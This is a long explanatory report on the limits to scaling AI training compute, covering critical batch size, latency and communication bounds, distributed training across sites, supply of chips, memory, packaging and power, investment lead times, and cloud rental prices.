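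Based on these measurements, Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B by starting with a small batch and doubling it as the critical batch size grew. The run used 43% fewer updates than the original and reached a slightly lower loss.

It is less clear how the critical batch size behaves at larger scales. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly on the size of the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of updates needed to reach a given loss. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fit by Zhang and colleagues in tokens:

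critical batch size ≈ 22.9 × (training tokens)^0.47

A hundred times as much text would allow a batch about nine times as large. For the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives about 36 million tokens, roughly twice what Meta used. Merrill and colleagues saw growth level off within a run, which does not fit easily with a law under which batch size keeps rising, and they say it is unclear whether their growth curves would produce such a law.

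### The latency bound

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the number of updates to work out the shortest possible run, assuming unlimited chips. In their simplified model, each layer consists of two matrix multiplications. The forward pass has to do them one after the other, and so does the backward pass. (Chips can compute the parameters' own gradients on the side.) Every update therefore contains 4 multiplications per layer that must follow one another:

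shortest update = 4 × layers × latency of one multiplication

Under the Chinchilla rule, the run needs 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of updates is 20 × parameters ÷ batch size. Multiplying the two gives:

shortest run = 80 × parameters × layers × latency ÷ batch size

They assume a latency of 9 microseconds. On Nvidia's A100, they found that standard software took at least about 4.5 microseconds to multiply matrices, however small, and sending the result to other chips takes microseconds more. They also assume 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

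| | 2 trillion parameters | 500 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 40 trillion | 10,000 trillion |
| Updates | 10 million | 2.5 billion |
| Shortest run | 10 hours | 104 days |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The smaller model is about the size of the one that would take the hypothetical developer 145 days to train on 100,000 H100s. If latency were the only limit, the run could finish overnight, so the constraint is how fast the chips can do the arithmetic. Real runs are also far from the latency limit. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so each update must take at least 4.5 milliseconds, and Meta's updates took more than a thousand times as long.

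Three months would be too short to train the larger model. Under these assumptions, the largest model that could be trained in that time has about 440 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding more chips would not raise this limit.

Epoch AI estimated this "latency wall" in 2024 and got a similar result from quite different assumptions. It counted eight successive multiplications per layer instead of four, because a real language model also has attention, and allowed nine months for the run and a batch of 60 million tokens. With latencies typical of chips within one server, the largest feasible run was 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. But a cluster of 300 million H100s would have to combine results across many servers, which raises the delay per multiplication from about 14 to 50 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch's overall range for the limit was 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³²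 FLOP.

### When chips start to wait for data

Data movement becomes a problem much earlier. When a server holds a square block of a layer's parameters and exchanges partial results with other servers, halving the block's side cuts the arithmetic to a quarter but the exchange only to half. Below a certain size, the exchange therefore takes longer than the arithmetic. That size is about 26,400 by 26,400 parameters for a server of eight H100s on a normal cluster network, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula. The largest matrices in the layers of Llama 3.1 405B have only a quarter more parameters than that, so Meta would have gained little by splitting one between two servers.

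Developers also cannot keep dividing the batch among more servers. Each server should process at least about 590 tokens at a time, or it will spend too long reading and rewriting gradients in memory. A larger cluster therefore stays efficient only if the matrices or the batch grow with it, and both grow more slowly than training compute.

To find out where this starts to matter, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs of increasing size and searched for the best way to divide each among the chips. They set the threshold at 80% of the utilisation a single GPU can sustain. With H100s, utilisation falls below that level at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for ordinary models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy about 6.4 million H100s for three months at 40% utilisation. They give round figures of 10²⁸ FLOP for the start of the decline and 10³¹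 FLOP for the point at which runs become infeasible.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, it will pass 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027 and 2 × 10³¹ in early 2032. However, the lower threshold applies to H100s with fast links only within groups of eight. In the simulation, fast links between all the chips raised it to 4 × 10²⁹. The threshold for current systems with 72 linked GPUs should fall between those two values, although their faster chips also need more data.

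### What could move the limits

Hardware improvements help most when they are combined. Cutting all latencies to a tenth, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think is close to the most that current technology allows, raises the threshold for H100s from 2 × 10²⁸ to only 10²⁹ FLOP. The same cut combined with fast links everywhere raises it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Developers might well run out of money before reaching that limit. At the rental prices of September 2024, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars.

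The batch size matters even more, because the largest feasible run is proportional to the square of the ratio of batch size to layers. Doubling the usable batch allows a run four times as large, as does halving the number of layers. For their main results, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported growth closer to the cube root, and under that assumption the point at which utilisation starts to fall rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The two researchers consider this rather optimistic.

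The fit by Zhang and colleagues lies between the two. Under the Chinchilla rule, it implies that the critical batch size grows with roughly the fourth root of compute, starting from a larger batch. The model with 500 trillion parameters would then have a batch of about 760 million tokens. It would probably also be deeper, with about 820 layers if it followed the pattern of the models DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla study. The shortest run would then take less than five days instead of 104. But this extrapolates from models of up to 1.2 billion parameters to one about 400,000 times larger. If the critical batch size levels off instead, the original bound is closer to the truth.

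New optimisers may also raise the critical batch size. Adam adjusts each parameter separately, whereas Muon and SOAP account for how the parameters in a matrix work together. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph noted that methods of this general kind could greatly increase the critical batch size, but doubted that they would ever be practical for frontier runs. Khona, Vavre and colleagues tested Muon and SOAP at Nvidia on models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active (*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026). Models trained with either optimiser still learned as much per token with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while those trained with AdamW, the usual version of Adam, did worse as batches grew.

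These tests are not enough to conclude that the largest feasible run is 625 times as large as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simple formula implies. That would follow if a batch of 100 million tokens worked where the formula assumes 4 million. Even on 3 trillion tokens, the most that Khona and colleagues used, training their largest model would take only about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The mixture-of-experts design also made large batches easier to use. Their largest model sends each token to 6 of 512 experts, so a batch of 100 million tokens gives each expert only about 1.2 million on average, although the attention layers and other shared parameters still process the full batch.

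### How long a run can usefully last

A developer short of chips can also train for longer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits are for a three-month run. In their simple formulas, the largest possible run grows with the square of the time allowed, so nine months would raise both limits about ninefold.

Developers have been lengthening training runs for years. Epoch AI looked at 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). Epoch also estimated that longer runs supplied a third of all growth in training compute since 2018, which looks a little high beside this figure. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.4 times a year accounts for only about a fifth of fivefold annual growth in training compute, though the two estimates cover different periods.

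The limit on duration is economic. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a certain date and must choose when to start training. An early start gives the chips more time, but it commits the developer to the chips and methods of that moment, and both are improving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing speed each year. Together, a year's delay makes every dollar-month of training about four times as productive. The value of a run lasting t years is then proportional to:

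t ÷ 4.05^t

A run achieves the most by its release date if it lasts 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's central estimate (its interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months). A four-month run achieves about 20% less because the chips have too little time. An 18-month run achieves 30% less because it uses old methods and hardware for too long. But the peak is fairly flat, and a one-year run loses only about 6%, so nine months is a point of diminishing returns that some developers may well go past.

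The result also depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI puts in a range of twofold to sixfold a year. The best length for a run is about a year at the slow end of that range and under six months at the fast end. The model assumes that progress is smooth and leaves out growing budgets, because a developer could probably add newly bought chips to a run already in progress.

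If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

### Training across distant sites

Those extra chips may not all fit at one site, mainly because a site can draw only so much power. Developers can spread a run over several sites, and ordinary data parallelism still works if the links between them are good enough. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI considered data centres around the United States connected by an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run could have up to 240 million updates. With a batch of 60 million tokens, that is enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

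The capacity of the links is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, exchanging the gradients through a single large 2024 network switch would take about 5 seconds per update, which would limit a 300-day run to around 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. More fibre and switches would raise this limit, and Epoch AI expected links good enough for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030, at a modest cost compared with the chips. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, though it is unclear how far apart they were.

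Developers without such links can exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2024, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own text for, say, 100 updates, then calculates how far the parameters have moved. The sites average these changes, and a second optimiser applies the average to the shared model as if it were a gradient, with some momentum from earlier exchanges. Every site then continues from the updated model. The momentum makes the model much better than simply averaging the copies would.

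Suppose two sites were each training Llama 3.1 405B at Meta's speed and exchanged one 16-bit number per parameter at every update. Each site would have to send 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, which takes a link of about 1,000 gigabits per second. Exchanging only once every 100 updates would lower the average to about 10 gigabits per second.

Plain DiLoCo still sends all the data at once, so a slow link leaves the chips waiting at each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The sites keep training while a fragment is being sent and add the result a few updates later, with little effect on quality.

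The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) includes a small comparison using perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. With two machines, ordinary training reached 34.1, while DiLoCo reached 35.4 with an exchange every 128 updates and 36.4 with one every 512. If the scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues held for so small a model, making up the difference would take roughly 20% more compute in the first case and 40% in the second. With four machines, though, DiLoCo at 128 updates did better than ordinary training, so the extra compute needed is uncertain. The reported drop in traffic, from 200,000 GB to 94 GB, is also much larger than exchanging every 128 updates can explain, which suggests that the ordinary run was unusually wasteful.

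The shared exchange makes every site wait for the slowest, so several newer methods try to remove it. *NoLoCo* (2025), from the company Gensyn, never synchronises all the parameters at once. It reports training up to four times as fast as DiLoCo and up to 4% lower perplexity.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which groups of chips, called learners, work at their own pace. A central program collects fragments of the model and combines them once a minimum number of learners have sent theirs, waiting briefly for more if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that breaks down rejoins later with the current parameters.

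The main benefit of dividing a cluster into several learners is protection against failures. In Google's simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average, a single synchronised run spent 18% of the cluster's time on useful work. Letting the run continue on the remaining chips after a failure raised this to 40%, and dividing the cluster into 16 learners raised it to 86%. The assumed failure rate is about six times the rate of unexpected interruptions that Meta recorded per GPU for Llama 3.1 405B. At Meta's rate, a single synchronised run would be interrupted this often only at around 14 million chips.

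Google reports that the resulting models, including mixture-of-experts models and models that handle images, are about as good as those from ordinary training. But the millions of chips were simulated, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a related method for training models of more than 100 billion parameters over slow links. Under the Chinchilla rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/400 of the estimate for Grok 4.

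## How fast the world's supply of AI computing can grow

Spreading a training run over several sites helps only if there are enough chips and enough power to run them. The main components of AI chips have been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI. People in the industry use "shortage" to describe several different problems, and more money would solve only some of them.

The physical ceiling on AI computing is the most the world can produce by a given date, whatever anyone offers to pay. On a podcast in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why his company had not ordered $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027. His first reason was that "it can't be produced," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026).

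Most limits on the supply of AI computing come from lead times, the delays between deciding to pay for capacity and being able to use it. Companies could make far more chips in 2035 than in 2027 if they started building the factories now. Until those factories open, buyers bid against one another for the chips that existing factories produce, so long lead times also raise prices.

Finally, buying compute can be too risky even when it is available. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027 and its revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He saw this risk even though he thought AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners could exist within a few years, which would seem to justify buying as much compute as possible.

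### Lithography and logic chips

Chips start as round slices of silicon called wafers. A factory, or fab, builds the circuits layer by layer, using lithography machines that project each pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

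ASML cannot build its chipmaking machines fast enough to meet demand. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). In October 2026, its chief executive said that planned supply would not fully meet demand in either year. Some customers were already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030, according to *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (IBTimes Australia, 2026). Customers have no other supplier, but ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers.

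The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, the ones that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. An AI chip designer that needed more wafers could outbid other buyers, so the supply of logic chips was less of a constraint than memory or packaging.

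AI computing can grow faster than wafer production for a while, because chips get faster and AI can take a larger share of the wafers. In its 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year and that output of advanced wafers would grow by at most 20% a year. At those rates, if each chip used the same amount of silicon, AI's share of wafers would have to rise about 1.45-fold each year for the total computing power of new AI chips to grow 2.5-fold. That would take its share from 12% in 2025 to roughly half by 2029, and AI chip makers would have to outbid phone makers for the wafers.

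TSMC is also expanding. It has kept its 2026 budget for factories and equipment at $60 billion to $64 billion and expects to spend more over 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). 张's *台积电法说会* (2026) reports from the company's October investor call that its second fab in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. Another fab, in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, should follow in the first half of 2028 and will use TSMC's 3 nm process, which is required to make Nvidia's next generation of AI chips.

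### Memory and packaging

An AI chip keeps the model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked DRAM, the working memory also found in phones and computers. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity. Memory was the main limit on AI chip production in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) described all three suppliers as effectively sold out in May and forecast that the bottleneck would last through 2027.

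Part of the reason is that each new chip uses more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, more than twice as much as the H200. The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, HBM made up two-thirds of component costs.

The four designers already took over 90% of the HBM supply in 2025, so AI companies can't get more by outbidding phone makers. Memory makers have to build new production lines or convert lines that make ordinary DRAM, and converting lines spreads the shortage to other products. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, guessed that DRAM prices had risen five- to sevenfold, but said he did not know the exact figure. Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026), which reports his remarks, also cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that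 PC shipments would fall 11.3% in 2026.

New production lines take years to build, and SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last until 2030. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new lines, including the EUV machines. This might get SK Hynix more machines, but ASML's output limits the total available to memory makers and TSMC. Memory makers already accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

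Packaging joins the logic and memory into one unit. In TSMC's process, called CoWoS, the logic chip and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon whose dense wiring connects them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. Logic production takes place about sixteen weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging about eight weeks before.

Packaging was the tightest stage in late 2024 and early 2025, and TSMC has since expanded it quickly:

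| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (projected) | 120,000–140,000 |

The first three rows are the estimates Epoch AI uses. The projection comes from the research firm TrendForce, as reported by techsoda (2026) in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026. By then, a shortage of memory to package kept AI chips from becoming easier to get.

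### Power and buildings

A finished chip is useless without a building that can power and cool it. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in storage that it could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells", or buildings ready for them (quoted by the investor Tunguz). In February 2026, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said power and land were among the constraints that worried him most.

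An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts at peak including its share of the supporting hardware and cooling. The 16,000 or so H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B therefore needed about 27 megawatts (MW). The largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, according to Epoch AI. The largest known one, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and needs roughly 650 watts for each H100-equivalent. Newer chips therefore do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same power.

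Developers can afford the electricity. The 2024 study estimated that if they had to pay for new gas-fired power stations to run their H100s, their hardware costs would rise by about 20%. The increase could reach 40% by 2030, because chips were becoming cheaper faster than they were becoming more energy-efficient.

Delivering the power is harder. Companies could build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new plants in the United States had recently waited five years on average for a connection to the grid. A transformer could take up to two years to arrive, and a transmission line typically took about ten years to complete. A developer can avoid some of these delays by putting the data centre next to a power station. Amazon did this at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but two utilities challenged its plan to buy 960 MW there, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the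 grid's costs.

### The 2024 forecast

Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For each of four possible limits, it estimated how much supply would exist in 2030, how much of it one developer could get, and the largest run that would allow. It assumed runs would last two to nine months. Its model drew most inputs at random from ranges and linked some of them, so that slower chip improvement, for example, tended to come with longer runs.

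The calculation for power started with total US data-centre capacity of about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023. The company with the largest share might get a third of that and use 80% of it, about 8 GW, for one training run.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW of power. It would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's, but Epoch AI expected it to need only 1/24 as much power per FLOP. This reduction combined a factor of 4 from more efficient chips, 2 from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and 3 from longer runs, which need less power at any one time.

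The study gave these ranges for 2030:

| Limit | Supply for one run | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

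Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips, with latency further off. The low ends of its ranges for power, chips and data are all below that figure, so runs could well fall short of it.

Data was the least certain limit. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, but Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held only about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. Developers would have to repeat text, add images and video, or have models write new training data. Epoch AI estimated that generating data with models would roughly double the compute needed, if the quality was good enough.

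The study covered only technical feasibility. It put the cost of the chips and data centres for such a run at hundreds of billions of dollars, and reached no conclusion on whether anyone would pay for them.

### The forecast against the figures of late 2026

Training compute has grown faster than the study assumed. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the assumed fourfold annual growth would have brought them to 2 × 10²⁶ a year later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used more than twice that. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029.

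The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. That is within the study's range of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year, which combines expected growth of 30% to 100% a year in the number of chips with an assumed 44% annual improvement per chip. Packaging grew by almost 90% in 2025, faster than the 60% a year TSMC had announced.

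The study's forecast of 30 GW for all AI data centres in the United States in 2030 now looks cautious. OpenAI has told investors that it expects to have about 30 GW of its own by then, up from 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Inc. Russia, citing Bloomberg. The figure comes from a sales pitch in which OpenAI compared itself with Anthropic, so the capacity may never materialise. Still, OpenAI reported that its capacity had tripled in 2025.

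Construction has also kept pace, and a gigawatt-scale data centre now takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months. At those rates, computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year and power by about 2.3, which implies that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

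At 40% utilisation, a nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at a single site would need about 21 million H100-equivalents, 14 times as many as Colossus 2 has. If the size of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 21 million in early 2029. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with the 6 million or so that the trend implies. At Hyperion's slower pace, a single site would not reach 21 million until the spring of 2030, just early enough to finish a nine-month run by the end of that year. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the site would need about 4 GW of power.

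Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so it may be missing larger sites. A developer could also reach the target sooner by linking several sites.

### Can training compute keep outgrowing chip sales?

If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total stock of AI computing will eventually grow at that rate too. Training compute can then grow fivefold a year only if, each year, the largest run takes about twice the share of the chips, keeps them for about twice as long, or does some of both.

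Longer training runs have contributed a factor of about 1.4 a year to growth, but extending them further will probably stop being worthwhile around 2027. Developers could also improve utilisation, but even an increase from 40% to 60% would cover the difference between fivefold and 2.5-fold annual growth for less than eight months, so the rest would have to come from the chips.

Developers have some room to shift chips into training. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s running for 100 days. At 1,700 watts each, those chips would draw about 175 MW, or 9% of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. If OpenAI had used 9% of its capacity for its largest run that year and doubled the share annually, it would reach 36% in 2027 and 72% in 2028, leaving little for users and experiments. Using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI similarly estimated that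 frontier developers could sustain fivefold growth for another one to two years by devoting more of their compute to training.

A developer can also take compute from competitors. OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts tripled in 2025, before counting gains in chip efficiency, so its computing power probably grew considerably faster than the world's. This cannot continue for long. OpenAI plans to go from 1.9 GW to 30 GW in five years, which would multiply its capacity by about 1.7 each year, or its computing power by 2.5 if chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate. The plan would therefore expand its compute no faster than worldwide chip sales.

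The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the average rate, increasing computing power 2.5 times a year requires spending to grow about 1.7 times a year. The cost of the largest training runs has been rising faster, at 3.5 times a year. If that continues, it would go from the $490 million that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4 to about $74 billion by mid-2029.

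Training compute could therefore keep growing fivefold a year until 2027 or perhaps 2028, but that pace can last much longer only if chip production accelerates. A hundredfold increase takes just under three years at fivefold annual growth and five years at 2.5-fold annual growth.

### Lead times and the case for a slowdown

Chip sales could themselves slow down, because larger purchases take longer to fulfil. A developer spending a few million dollars can rent chips almost at once, but one spending hundreds of billions needs factories that do not exist yet. Epoch AI estimates the lead times as follows:

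| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

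The amounts are a developer's total investment in compute, not the price of the item. For example, a developer spending $300 billion might need more chips than existing fabs could supply, although a fab itself does not cost that much.

Lead times matter because investors do not know what the next model will earn. If they paid for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, an overestimate would be ruinous. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting model to reach customers, and then decide about the next. It estimates that the wait grows by about a year with each tenfold increase, so growth slows even if every model is a commercial success.

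Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The size of the delay is uncertain. The lead times in the table are consistent with about an extra year for each tenfold increase, but Epoch AI refers to eight months in its closing remarks and suggests that four months is plausible. The argument also depends on investors needing to see a model's revenue before they pay for the next step. If they could predict revenue from benchmarks, or signed contracts before construction started, they would not need to wait.

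Developers have also beaten the usual lead times. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. The slowdown article gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI now expects 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028, though the older date may refer to a later stage of construction. TSMC's additional fab in Tainan is due to start production less than two years after the company announced it. TSMC already has fabs in the city and may have started work before the announcement, so this doesn't show that a company could build one elsewhere as quickly.

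Other delays could make the slowdown worse. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out the time it takes to train enough workers for the expansion. It also allows 12 to 18 months for ASML to deliver a lithography machine, but customers already asking about 2029 evidently expect a longer wait.

### Sold-out suppliers and double counting

Suppliers' order books suggest customers would buy more if they could. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has said demand exceeds supply. Micron has commitments for more than 75% of its shipments in fiscal 2027 and cannot say when supply will catch up. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, has almost no capacity left for 2027, and its customers are reserving capacity for 2028. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports these statements alongside Altman's warning on 16 November 2026 that some of the expected demand may not exist.

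格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026) reports Altman as saying that many companies now make AI chips and expect to sell most of them to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. Each negotiates with the same component suppliers, he said, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". For a long time, he explained, the industry had essentially one chip supplier, which could ask companies like OpenAI what they needed and plan production accordingly. With several suppliers, more than one can plan for the same purchase. If OpenAI wants a million chips and three designers each expect to win 60% of the order, together they will ask TSMC and the memory makers for enough parts to build 1.8 million.

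Altman expected the need for computing to keep growing in the long run and doubted only that supply would match it over shorter periods. At the same event, he said the world had failed to build enough memory capacity. OpenAI had at various times run short of memory, assembled servers, data-centre space or "some random component". Memory can be scarce today even if designers' combined plans for 2028 are too high.

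He also has an interest in the matter, since chipmakers who worry about finding customers offer buyers better prices. Some of the evidence of scarcity is also harder to explain by double counting. Micron's figure refers to commitments, and ASML's customers base their plans partly on long-term commitments from their own customers. High memory prices show that buyers are paying for chips now, although those who expect a shortage may order more than they need.

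Even firm commitments depend on whether the buyers can pay. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If a few large buyers cut back together, chipmakers could have unsold stock within months, while fabs ordered during the shortage would keep opening for years. Suppliers that fear this have reason to expand cautiously, which would prolong the shortage if demand stays high.

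## Renting compute: cloud contracts and dependence on suppliers

A developer's access to compute is the part of the total supply that it can use. A large training run needs thousands of chips for months, all in one place and joined by fast links. Even if the world has millions of suitable chips, other companies may have reserved most of them, and the rest may be scattered among many sites or free for only a few weeks.

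### Four ways to get chips

A developer can buy chips, lease them and install them in a data centre, reserve capacity from a cloud company, or rent it by the hour.

| | Cost | Wait | Commitment | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Full price up front, but cheap per hour if the chips stay busy | About 6 months, or 1–3 years with a new data centre | The chips' working life | Suitable |
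| Lease chips | Fixed rent, plus a building and power | Similar to owning | About 5 years, with few ways out | Suitable |
| Reserve cloud capacity | Lower hourly price than short-term rental | Often 12–18 months for large amounts | Usually years, often payable even if unused | Suitable if the contract covers one linked cluster |
| Rent by the hour | Usually the highest hourly price | Almost none, if chips are free | None | Rarely suitable, because the available groups are small |

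The loans for Anthropic's new data centres give a rough idea of what it costs to own compute. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of chips and $15.2 billion for buildings with room for 1.43 GW. That comes to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, excluding electricity and any money the builders put in themselves.

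Renting a chip for years can cost more than buying it. At $2.74 an hour, a recent price for an H100, five years of continuous use costs about $120,000. The chip sold for about $30,000 when new, so an owner could spend another $60,000 on the server, network, building and electricity and still pay less than a renter, as long as the chip stayed busy and useful for all five years.

For a single run, a short contract can cost less in total despite its higher hourly price. A developer that needs a cluster for four months would pay less at $5 an hour for those months than at $3 an hour for a full year.

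### Rental prices in 2026

In mid-October, neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, charged about $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer chips cost several times as much. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85.

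Renting 100,000 H100s for 145 days, enough for the hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost about $950 million at $2.74 per chip per hour. A linked cluster of that size would probably cost more per chip than an ordinary rental.

Prices from different sources are hard to compare. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, gives a transaction price of $6.53 for the H200, more than twice the October price of an H100. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. Rents may have risen between the two dates, but the two indexes probably also cover different kinds of deals. When S&P Global Energy launched daily price assessments for rented GPUs, it said that prices vary with the chip, the provider, the type of service and the contract.

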